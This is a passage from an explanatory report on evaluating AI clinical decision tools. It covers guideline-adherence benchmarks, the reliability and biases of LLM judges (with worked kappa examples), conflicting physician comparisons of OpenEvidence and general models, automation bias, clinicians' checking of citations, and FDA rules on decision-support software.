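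The recognition task puts the recommendation in front of the model, so a model can find it by careful reading even if it has never seen the guideline. Tan and colleagues' interpretation of the difference between the two tasks as a gap between knowing the guidelines and applying them is therefore too strong. The model has to supply only the title from memory, and even GPT-5 succeeded at that less than a third of the time.

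The adherence task may understate how well the models would manage a patient, because the model gets only one reply and the judge checks it for one recommendation. If the woman planning a pregnancy asks about folic acid, a model might first ask what operation she had, or advise her to see her family doctor for blood tests. Either could be a reasonable next step, but neither would count. Tan and colleagues make the related point that failing one of their synthetic conversations shows that the model misses the recommendation in at least one situation, but passing does not show that it would follow the recommendation in others.

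All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The pattern across the columns is more useful than any single figure, and it suggests that an agent without retrieval will often give guideline-based advice that it cannot attribute to the right guideline.

A model can even follow a guideline that did not exist when the model was released. Tan and colleagues examined 20 such cases for GPT-4o. Some of the recommendations repeated older ones, such as yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or more. A 2019 consensus paper had already covered material similar to a 2025 guideline's advice on weight-loss surgery. Other recommendations could be followed with tact alone, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. Adherence to a guideline is therefore weak evidence that a model has used it.

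CPGBench and AMIE's study both used patient cases written to fit a guideline. Neither includes many patients for whom the obvious recommendation is wrong, like the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, so a model could do well on both by applying every recommendation it recognised.

### Errors that remain with the right guideline in hand

These problems become less common when the search finds the right text, but they do not go away. Even when given the correct new edition of a guideline, the Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested failed to follow the changed advice in roughly one case in seven.

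*CARE-RAG* (2025) reports the same problem in a much narrower field. It uses the guidelines for written exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about the traumatic event over several sessions. The models made errors on clinician-vetted questions even though they were given the authoritative passages that answered them. A therapy protocol is a demanding test because its steps have a fixed order, so a model can repeat a correct instruction from the text but give it at the wrong point in treatment.

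Choosing the right recommendation is even harder with cancer guidelines. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network publishes much of its advice as branching flowcharts, in which the next step depends on the stage of the disease, genetic test results and earlier treatments. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) tests models on 121 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. Oncologists read each patient's history and marked which path through the guideline applied, and the models had to find the same path.

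This tests applicability more directly than CPGBench does, because the experts started with the patients and then looked for guidance that fitted them. It also shows more clearly where a plan goes wrong. If a model misreads a scan report and puts a patient at stage II instead of stage III, every later treatment in its plan could be a real recommendation, correctly quoted and cited, but for a different stage of cancer. Checking each citation separately would not reveal the error, but comparing the model's path with the oncologists' would show that it began at staging.

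## How far the judges can be trusted

Published rates of citation support and guideline adherence are only as reliable as the judges that produced them, and most of those judges are language models.

### Agreement, chance and Cohen's kappa

To validate a judge, researchers ask clinicians to mark a sample of the items it has already marked. The clinicians should not see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them, or know which system wrote each answer. Ideally, at least two clinicians mark each item, so the researchers also learn how often clinicians agree.

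The simplest result is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the clinician gave the same verdict. It can be high by luck alone. If both mark 95% of citations as supported, they will agree on about 90% of them even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that a set of plans contains 200 citations. A doctor finds that 190 support their claims and 10 do not. Three automated judges then mark the same citations:

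| | Unsupported citations caught, of 10 | Sound citations wrongly flagged, of 190 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Judge A | 3 | 3 | 95% | 0.35 |
| Judge B | 9 | 9 | 95% | 0.62 |

Judge A agrees with the doctor on 190 of 200 citations (0.95), of which both mark 187 as supported and 3 as unsupported. Judge A marks 97% of all citations as supported and the doctor marks 95%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.923. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or 0.35.

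All three judges agree with the doctor 95% of the time, even though one reads nothing and Judge A misses seven of the ten unsupported citations. Their kappa scores differ, but Judge B's score of 0.62 alone doesn't show that it caught nine of the ten or that half of its 18 warnings were false. Researchers should therefore also publish the counts of missed citations and false warnings.

Which judge is better also depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants a warning about bad citations should choose Judge B. A researcher who wants to know how common bad citations are would get a closer estimate from Judge A. If the true rate is 5%, Judge A would report 3% and Judge B would report 9%.

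The gap between agreement and kappa appears in real data too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked models' answers as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, but their mean kappa was 0.61. The gap was widest for two small models that rarely answered correctly.

Some validation checks can find only one kind of error. For example, doctors agreed with 105 of 110 rejections by SourceCheckup's judge. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many unsupported statements it accepted.

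### Gemini's preference for AMIE's plans

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models as judges and describes several biases that can distort the results. A judge may prefer the first of two answers, the longer one, the more fluent one, or one from a related model.

In AMIE's design tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the generated plans to expert-written ones 75% to 95% of the time. AMIE's developers showed it each pair of plans in random order to guard against order bias. It had to pick a winner on every criterion and could not call a tie.

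*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* warns of two biases in its supplement. Self-enhancement bias is a model's preference for text like its own, and AMIE's plans were written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from the same family as the judge. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. For two of the nine criteria, the judge also had to choose the more detailed plan, which would tend to favour a longer plan even if the judge were unbiased.

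The team relies only on the differences between designs, which is sound if the judge's biases raise every design's scores equally. That seems reasonable for self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own output, since the same model wrote all the plans. It is less safe for verbosity, because if writing several drafts first made the plans longer, the judge may have scored them higher for their length.

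The team later simulated its whole study with language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients in 100 cases and graded 12 versions of the agent. It rated the management plan as appropriate in 94% to 95% of visits when the agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 70% to 82% when the agent ran on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The newer model is probably better, but it was also rating plans produced by the same model. The team left guideline criteria out of this simulation because they had not optimised the judge to consult guideline text.

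### MIRA's adherence judge, checked by a physician

The automated judge that scored MIRA's guideline adherence has a stronger validation. One of the *Nature* referees had objected that judges built on GPT-4o were scoring an agent from the same model family, and might reward its style. The referee suggested that clinicians re-mark a sample or that a model from another company act as judge. Ferber and colleagues chose the clinician, and a board-certified physician checked 256 adherence decisions:

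| | Judge: followed the guideline | Judge: did not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician: followed the guideline | 157 | 6 |
| Physician: did not | 8 | 85 |

The judge and the physician agreed on 242 of the 256 decisions (94.5%), which gives a kappa of 0.88. Both verdicts were common in this sample, so the high agreement is better evidence that the judge is reliable than it was for the invented citations. The judge still marked as adherent 8 of the 93 treatments that the physician considered non-adherent. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the adherence rate would be 64.5% based on its verdicts, compared with 63.7% based on the physician's.

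The judge made nine errors in 96 decisions on antibiotics and three in 96 on pain relief, perhaps because the pain relief criteria were simpler. In the guideline text that Ferber and colleagues prepared for appendicitis, the entry on pain relief is a single word, while the antibiotic entry lists drugs, doses and alternatives for patients with allergies. Most guideline recommendations are more like the antibiotic entry, so the overall figure of 94.5% may overstate how reliably a judge would assess whole management plans.

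These figures by drug type cover only 240 of the 256 decisions. The other 16 are probably the decisions about blood thinners for pulmonary embolism, which the team scored in the main study but omitted from this breakdown.

To check for favouritism, the team compared the judge's errors on MIRA's and the physicians' treatments for the same cases. Among 54 pairs, the judge was wrong about one of MIRA's treatments and three of the physicians'. These results show no sign of bias, but the test was small. Only five pairs could have revealed the most worrying error, which would be to pass MIRA's non-adherent treatment while correctly failing the physicians'.

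However, bias towards MIRA could not explain most of its 35-point lead over the board-certified physicians. If half of the 256 decisions concerned MIRA and all 14 errors had been in its favour, the errors would have added only about 11 points. One physician supplied all the reference verdicts, which is a bigger limitation because nobody knows how often a second physician would have disagreed.

### A judge that works on one task may fail on another

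*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models could reproduce 9,217 physician scores collected from seven earlier studies. On management cases, the best of the three leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with physicians 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time. On emergency department cases, the same model agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time.

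The judges also disagreed with each other. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 matched them only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three on one set of cases and the most lenient on another, so a researcher can't correct a judge's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

Training helped more than better instructions did. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. The trained model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other on three of the five tasks, but not on management. An automatically optimised prompt lowered the untrained model's agreement on management cases from 72% to 63%.

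Even if a judge scores exactly as physicians do, a plan could score well on a poor test without fitting the patient. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each management case, about 40 words or fewer, and it still earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five questions. They suggest that the questions themselves contained key details and that the marking schemes rewarded good guesses.

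*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, since agreement on factual completeness may not carry over to safety or the choice of treatment. The same applies to citations, because a judge that checks support well may still check applicability poorly.

### Two blinded comparisons with opposite winners

Studies that use physicians as judges can also reach conflicting results. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study from NYU Langone that found general-purpose models ahead of specialised medical tools, including OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature and gives references. Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found OpenEvidence ahead of general-purpose models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes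 the dispute that the *Nature Medicine* study started.

| | Feng and colleagues | *Nature Medicine* study |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from a workplace version of ChatGPT |
| Raters | 149 US physicians in 36 states, each in the relevant specialty | 12 physicians at one institution, three per answer |
| Method | Two answers side by side | One answer at a time, on a four-point scale |
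| General models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI |
| Criteria | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety |
| Rated highest | OpenEvidence | General models |

Both studies may have a conflict of interest. OpenEvidence helped plan Feng and colleagues' data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers is affiliated with the company and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It says they asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the study and had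 disclosed their interests as the journal and their institution required.

Feng and colleagues report a "win difference" for each system, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. In their main analysis, the results included:

| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
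| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |

The physicians behind these figures saw the answers without the citations, so they had to judge source quality from the wording, such as a sentence that names a guideline. Another 49 physicians saw the citations too, and OpenEvidence had a much larger lead in their ratings, +59.3 for source quality and +59.7 for verifiability.

Even those physicians probably opened few of the sources. Across the study, raters took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five criteria. The ratings therefore measure how authoritative and checkable an answer looks to a specialist. They can't establish that OpenEvidence's references support its claims more often than the other systems' references support theirs.

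### What could explain the opposite results

In each study, the winners did best on questions from their own kind of platform. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use ChatGPT and OpenEvidence for different purposes. Rodman, a physician who took no part in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for tricky cases.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the reversal, because both studies also used HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence there too, with a win difference of +14.1 for accuracy on 187 questions. In the *Nature Medicine* study, three AI models marked the HealthBench answers, and GPT scored 88.0% to OpenEvidence's 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The studies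 used different versions of GPT, but the change from AI judges to specialists may explain much of the reversal.

The general models may also have seen HealthBench answers during training. Peer reviewers raised this problem with the *Nature Medicine* study, and the team responded by adding the 100 real questions and the physician raters. Those results are stronger evidence, though the criteria may have favoured general models because they write fluently. The full set of questions is not public, so outsiders can't have other specialists mark them again.

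Answer length also mattered in Feng and colleagues' study, where GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When it gave the longer answer, its win difference for accuracy was +2.1 instead of −23.2. Its low rank may therefore partly reflect its shorter answers, which a busy doctor might not mind.

The choice of raters may have helped OpenEvidence. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it a win difference of +33.8 for accuracy, compared with +22.6 from those without accounts. Among those who replied, familiarity may explain part of its lead, but not all of it.

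The two studies conflict in their overall rankings but not over references, which only Feng and colleagues asked about. Neither ranking is a safe guide to management plans. Many of Feng and colleagues' questions were short requests for a fact, such as the size that distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

### When the models mark each other

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the same pairs of answers, without the systems' names. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they ranked the other systems in a different order. Their judgments also showed larger differences between systems than the physicians' did.

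The team used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked them last. These values are rough because, with only four systems, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes tau by a third of a point.

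Buckley and colleagues had looked for this kind of self-preference on four of their tasks and found no systematic pattern. Their judges followed detailed marking schemes, whereas Feng and colleagues' judges had only a one-line question for each criterion, which probably left more room for self-preference. The versions also differed, so both findings could be right.

Combining judges did not solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues pooled the three models' verdicts, tau was only −0.067. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a similar test with four judges and 50 responses. On its own, GPT-5.5 accepted 17 responses that the stricter of two clinicians had rejected. Accepting any response that at least two judges approved still left 16 such errors. Requiring all four to approve roughly halved the number, but Grok, one of the four, did about as well alone. A panel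 of lenient judges needs a strict voting rule, and even then it may be no better than its best member.

### When specialists disagree with each other

A judge's score also depends on the clinicians who provide the reference verdicts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the author and one clinician agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but the two independent clinicians agreed much less (kappa 0.47). The evidence that the AI judges were too lenient was weaker when the more lenient clinician's verdicts were the reference.

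In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. The team counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale, a standard that two people choosing ratings at random would meet 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call agreement on those four criteria "moderate to high", but researchers usually describe values between 0.21 and 0.40 as only fair.

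The low kappa for verifiability means that one physician's opinion of how easy an answer is to verify is a very poor predictor of another's. Such ratings are also a weak standard for validating an automated judge. The low kappa doesn't invalidate OpenEvidence's average lead, however, because random differences between raters tend to even out over hundreds of comparisons.

AMIE's specialists appear to agree far better. The team reports a kappa above 0.8 for 41 of 46 criteria, but this is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%. By that measure, the invented judge that approves every citation would score 0.90 instead of 0.

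The team measured agreement on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the physician. It chose Randolph's kappa because the answer was so often yes, and other measures can fall sharply when one answer is rare, even if raters seldom disagree. This is reasonable for comparing AMIE with physicians, but a high value does not show that specialists could agree on which few plans were bad. The lowest value was 0.67, for a plan's overall consistency with guidelines, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 84%.

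Clinicians' mistakes matter most when bad citations are rare. In the invented set of 200 citations, suppose the doctor had rejected the 10 unsupported ones but also, by mistake, 6 of the 190 sound ones. A flawless judge would flag only the 10 unsupported ones, so it would appear to have missed 6 of 16 in the validation. A second clinician could prevent this by marking the same citations independently and settling disagreements with the first before anyone compares their verdicts with the judge's.

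## How clinicians rely on citations, and the harm an unsupported one can do

A clinician reading a management plan usually has no expert panel or automated judge to check it. If they act on the advice without opening its source, they may pass an error on to the patient. The harm from bad citations therefore depends on how many there are, what clinicians use AI tools for, and how often they check the sources.

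### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of how clinicians use such a tool. They analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 clinicians in the United States had sent to OpenEvidence since January 2024. By June 2026, monthly users had risen from 355 to 703,265, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly questions per user rose from 18 to almost 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026).

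The researchers had a language model sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose and topic. Of physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, 14.1% asked for information about drugs, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Nearly half were therefore about matters that belong in a management plan. Most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or examination questions, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*, so their reliability on treatment is largely unknown.

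Many of the questions were also outside the clinician's own field, from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. The 88% probably overstates the problem, because a question about a heart attack may count as cardiology even though emergency physicians treat heart attacks routinely. An eye surgeon who asks about a diabetes drug is more clearly outside their field.

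Physicians in their first ten years after graduating used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. They have had less time to gain the experience that helps them recognize a wrong dose.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. The study also had federal funding, and researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital led it, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Jena, the study's corresponding author, also took part in the blinded comparison by Feng and colleagues that ranked OpenEvidence first. The study counted questions and did not measure whether the answers were right or helped patients. These ties would matter more if it had, because a count leaves less room for bias.

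In an editorial accompanying the study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned readers not to treat a citation as validation. As Jeannot summarises the editorial, a reference doesn't guarantee that the system interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

### Two errors, and whether the source would have exposed them

Both faults can affect treatment. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined OpenEvidence's advice on medicines and published their findings in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

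Opening the source would probably have exposed the miscarriage error. A research paper normally describes its patients and their treatment in the abstract, so a doctor could have seen that those patients differed from the one in the question. But a doctor who checked only whether the paper contained the finding in the answer might have found it there and stopped.

Checking the citation is less certain to catch the dosing error. If the answer cited a guideline or the drug's official label, the correct dose should be in it, and a doctor who found the right line would see the mismatch. If it cited a trial that used an unusually high dose or studied a different group of patients, the dose in the source might match the one in the answer. The doctor would then need a second source, such as a pharmacist or a dosing reference. Bergsbaken similarly advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources".

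The same distinction applies to the errors in earlier examples:

| Error in the plan | Would opening the cited source expose it? |
|---|---|
| A guideline that the model made up | Yes, because there is nothing to open |
| An identifier that leads to a paper on children's eyeglasses | Yes, at a glance |
| "Should start" where the guideline has "consider" | Yes, if the reader compares the wording |
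| A target for clinic readings applied to home readings | Only if the reader notices which readings the passage covers |
| Advice from an edition that a newer one has replaced | Only if the reader looks for a newer one |
| Lisinopril for a woman who has had angioedema | Only if the reader goes on to the warnings and knows her history |
| A necessary test left out | No, because a missing action has no citation |

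Errors near the top of the table are embarrassing but fairly easy to catch, while those near the bottom are harder to catch, and some are more dangerous.

The Wisconsin errors and this table can't show how often OpenEvidence gets treatment wrong, and there is little independent evidence about the tool. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of research up to January 2026, found only eleven studies that evaluated it, with heterogeneous evidence.

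### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. It can lead a person to act on bad advice they would otherwise have rejected, as when a doctor prescribes the excessive heart dose. It can also lead them to overlook something because the machine didn't mention it, as when a doctor reads AMIE's plan for a suspected pheochromocytoma and doesn't think of genetic testing.

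In a 2023 experiment, clinicians made diagnoses with predictions from AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Their accuracy fell to 61.7%, 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

The researchers also gave clinicians explanations that could help them spot the error. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted the body fat it had relied on. With such explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, so they recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points.

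Like those explanations, a citation lets the clinician see what the advice is supposedly based on. Citations may work better, because doctors read guidelines throughout their careers and a sentence about dosing is easier to interpret than a highlighted area of tissue. But the clinicians in the experiment had the explanation in front of them, whereas a doctor has to open a citation before it can help.

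Relying on a tool may also leave a doctor with less knowledge to check it against. In a study at University College London, 36 young adults looked at sets of pictures while in a brain scanner. The researchers then told them to remember the pictures, to forget them, or to expect a reminder during the test. When participants expected a reminder, a computer model classified their brain activity as forgetting 76% of the time. The researchers think forgetting in this case is a sensible use of limited memory.

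Nonalgorithmic connects this with medicine because a person can't verify an answer without knowing something to compare it with. The connection is plausible but indirect. Remembering pictures for a few moments is very different from learning which drugs harm the kidneys, and neither this study nor the *JAMA* one shows that clinicians are losing knowledge.

### What visible sources do to trust

To learn whether citations protect against automation bias or make it worse, researchers would have to show clinicians the same answers with and without sources, including some wrong answers. The closest published trials compare different systems instead.

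Carl and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study in Germany on decision support for urological cancers. They compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a system that retrieves text for GPT-4o before it answers. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, gives these results:

| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
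| Verifiability | 84% | 35% |

Physicians also trusted UroBot more, which was partly deserved because it was right more often. But the two systems differed in both the text they retrieved and the sources they displayed, so the trial can't separate the effect of seeing a source from the effect of getting a better answer.

UroBot also scored higher for verifiability than for correctness. If both figures are shares of the same answers, at least 11% of its answers were verifiable but not correct. Doctors who took the presence of a source as a sign of quality would have trusted these answers too much, though they might have found the mistakes by opening the sources.

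In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence's lead was much larger among physicians who could see the citations, although they probably opened few of them. Visible references may therefore raise a doctor's opinion of an answer before anyone has checked them.

Peng and Feng offer an untested explanation for how this could happen. They argue that if a source is hard to check, its presence on the screen may act as a stopping cue. The reader sees that evidence exists and feels that the checking is done.

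### How often clinicians open the sources

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often clinicians open the citations in an AI answer. The *JAMA* study covers 271 million questions but not what clinicians did with the answers. Nonalgorithmic lists this as one of the main gaps in research on clinical AI, along with whether clinicians keep checking as their trust grows.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews from the first half of 2025 with 15 primary care doctors, eight in the Netherlands and seven in the United States. All of them already used a language model at work, and five had a major IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so the group was probably more enthusiastic than most doctors.

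Several clinicians valued the tools for finding evidence quickly. One Dutch doctor no longer had to search PubMed because the tool "basically presents all the suitable research already for me". This saves time, but the doctor sees only the research the tool retrieves. A doctor who searches PubMed may come across a study that contradicts the first one they found.

Another Dutch doctor had a very sick patient of 60 and no idea what was wrong. A language model suggested a rare systemic disease, and the doctor confirmed this in a guidebook. This is a better check than opening the model's own citation, because the model had no part in choosing the guidebook.

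References can also win over doctors who distrust AI. The New York Times describes Ben Long, a Mississippi doctor who considers himself an AI sceptic but was reassured because OpenEvidence bases its answers only on high-quality, peer-reviewed information. He may well be right about the quality of the sources, but the Wisconsin miscarriage example shows that a tool can draw on genuine research and still give an answer that doesn't fit the question.

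On Sermo, a commercial network for doctors, one general practitioner reports using OpenEvidence frequently and taking an extra step to verify an answer "if I am suspicious". Most professionals treat most of their sources this way. It works when the doctor knows the subject, but works badly outside the doctor's field, where a wrong answer is less likely to look suspicious. Going by the *JAMA* figures, a large share of the questions could fall outside the doctor's field.

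These comments come from a few doctors, most of whom chose to talk about AI. They can show that some clinicians find references reassuring and check them selectively, but not how common this is.

Doctors are likely to check citations selectively because of the work involved. Physicians in the *JAMA* study asked an average of 37 questions in each month they used the platform. If opening and reading a source took three minutes, checking one source per answer would take less than two hours a month, which seems manageable. But AMIE's sample management plan has 17 pairs of action and cited document, so checking them at the same rate would take 51 minutes for one patient. This assumes the doctor can find the relevant passage in a long guideline within three minutes.

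### The case for citations

The alternatives to a cited AI answer are not necessarily better referenced. One doctor whom Super and colleagues interviewed would otherwise have phoned a specialist or sent a written question and waited a couple of days. The specialist's advice would probably have been better informed than the model's answer, but a colleague's advice over the phone rarely comes with a reference. The other common alternative is the doctor's own memory, which doesn't supply references either.

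Removing citations from AI answers would leave most of the errors in place and take away the easiest way to find them. With a citation, a doctor who doubts a dose can start with the cited document instead of searching from scratch. Even a bad citation can be useful, because a doctor who sees that the cited paper is obviously unrelated knows the advice needs another look.

Citations also help people who never meet the patient. AMIE's plan for the suspected pheochromocytoma names NICE's hypertension guideline, so a reader can discover that the guideline recommends a much faster referral than the plan does. Pharmacists, auditors and researchers can all check references this way. If one pharmacist finds a recurring error and the developer fixes it, every later user benefits, including those who never open a source.

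That benefit depends on keeping a record of what the clinician saw. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the tool from a Canadian perspective, describes asking it the same question about cervical screening twice, one month apart, and getting 10 new references in the second answer. An auditor who repeated a doctor's question later could therefore check different sources from the ones the doctor relied on. The review also found that answers often assume an American practitioner unless the user specifies otherwise, so a Canadian doctor might open a genuine source that supports the answer and still follow the wrong country's advice.

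The case for citations is strong when the reader has time to check them or someone else does, but weaker when a citation mainly gives a hurried doctor a reason not to check. Both situations probably occur every day, and nobody can tell which is more common without data on how often clinicians open sources.

### When software must let a clinician check its advice

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from the rules for medical devices only if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. Those rules can require a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is safe and effective before selling it.

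To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can include patient records, published studies and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

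The fourth condition concerns citations. The FDA's current guidance, which replaced a 2022 version in January 2026, advises developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it covers, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also alert the user to missing or unusual patient data. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

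Under the more lenient 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This may not cover a plan that names one blood pressure drug for a patient with several acceptable choices.

Neither the law nor the guidance defines an adequate citation, so developers have to work out what an independent review requires. Peng and Feng make a helpful distinction between nominal traceability, where a path to the evidence exists, and usable traceability, where the intended reader can follow and understand that path with effort proportionate to the decision. A link to a paywalled source, or to a document that takes half an hour to search, may provide only nominal traceability.

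By that standard, a list of references at the end of a plan would fail, because the doctor couldn't tell which reference supports which action. AMIE's citations are better because each is attached to an action, but they lead to whole documents. A doctor could in principle review the basis for each action, but probably not during a short appointment.

A usable citation for the 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure and kidney disease would contain more. For the plan to start lisinopril at 10 mg, it might give:

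| Part of the citation | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | 2025 American blood pressure guideline, recommendation on chronic kidney disease, Class 1 |
| Condition in the guideline | eGFR below 60 and at least 30 mg of albumin per gram of creatinine |
| Her results | eGFR 48, albumin 210 mg per gram |
| Not in this recommendation | The 10 mg dose |
| Exclusions to check | Pregnancy, previous angioedema |

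The guideline's exact words should appear beside this. A doctor could then reach the decision from the guideline and the patient's record without trusting the model, and would have a reason to look for the old note about her swollen tongue. The FDA doesn't explicitly ask for this much, but it seems close to the purpose of an independent review.

The word "basis" is harder to apply to a language model. Because AMIE's model drafts its plans before it reads any guidelines, a cited document may not be the reason for the action. On a strict reading, the clinician has then reviewed a justification, not the basis. A more practical reading is that the clinician needs enough evidence to judge the recommendation independently, however the model arrived at it. This reading seems more useful for patient safety, though a developer who relied on it would still need to describe honestly how the system works.

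The exemption is also limited because it depends on whether clinicians can review the advice and on what the maker intends, not on what clinicians do. A product with excellent citations could qualify even if hardly anyone opened them.

### OpenEvidence's response

Even a clinician who opens every source may reach the wrong answer if the sources are real but weak or out of date. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* gives the example of stents for stable angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion. Many studies supported stents for years before a large trial, COURAGE, undermined the case for them. Soon after that trial, a search would still have found more papers in favour of stents than against, and a doctor checking an answer that recommended stents would have found that each cited paper supported it.

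In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that addresses part of this problem. It scores the certainty of the literature that an answer cites and displays the score beside the answer (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The company adapted GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and many guideline panels use to rate evidence. It wants clinicians to see when an answer depends on a small observational study instead of a randomised trial, and to have a grade even for questions that no guideline covers.

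This could help with the angina example, because a large randomised trial should get a higher grade than many weaker studies. It could also save doctors time by letting them check the answers with low grades first, without having to assess each study's size and design.

However, a certainty grade describes the evidence, and a citation can fail to support a claim even when the evidence is excellent. If an answer gives the wrong dose and cites a large, careful trial, the trial still deserves a high grade, and a doctor prone to automation bias might take that grade as approval of the dose. The grade also can't replace the strength of a recommendation, which guideline panels rate separately.

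Whether EvidenceGrade would have helped with the miscarriage question depends on how closely it follows GRADE. Panels that use GRADE lower their certainty for indirectness, meaning that the studies involved different patients or treatments from those in the question. An automated version that did this well could have marked the miscarriage research down because it didn't apply. One that graded only the design and size of each study could have rated the same research highly.
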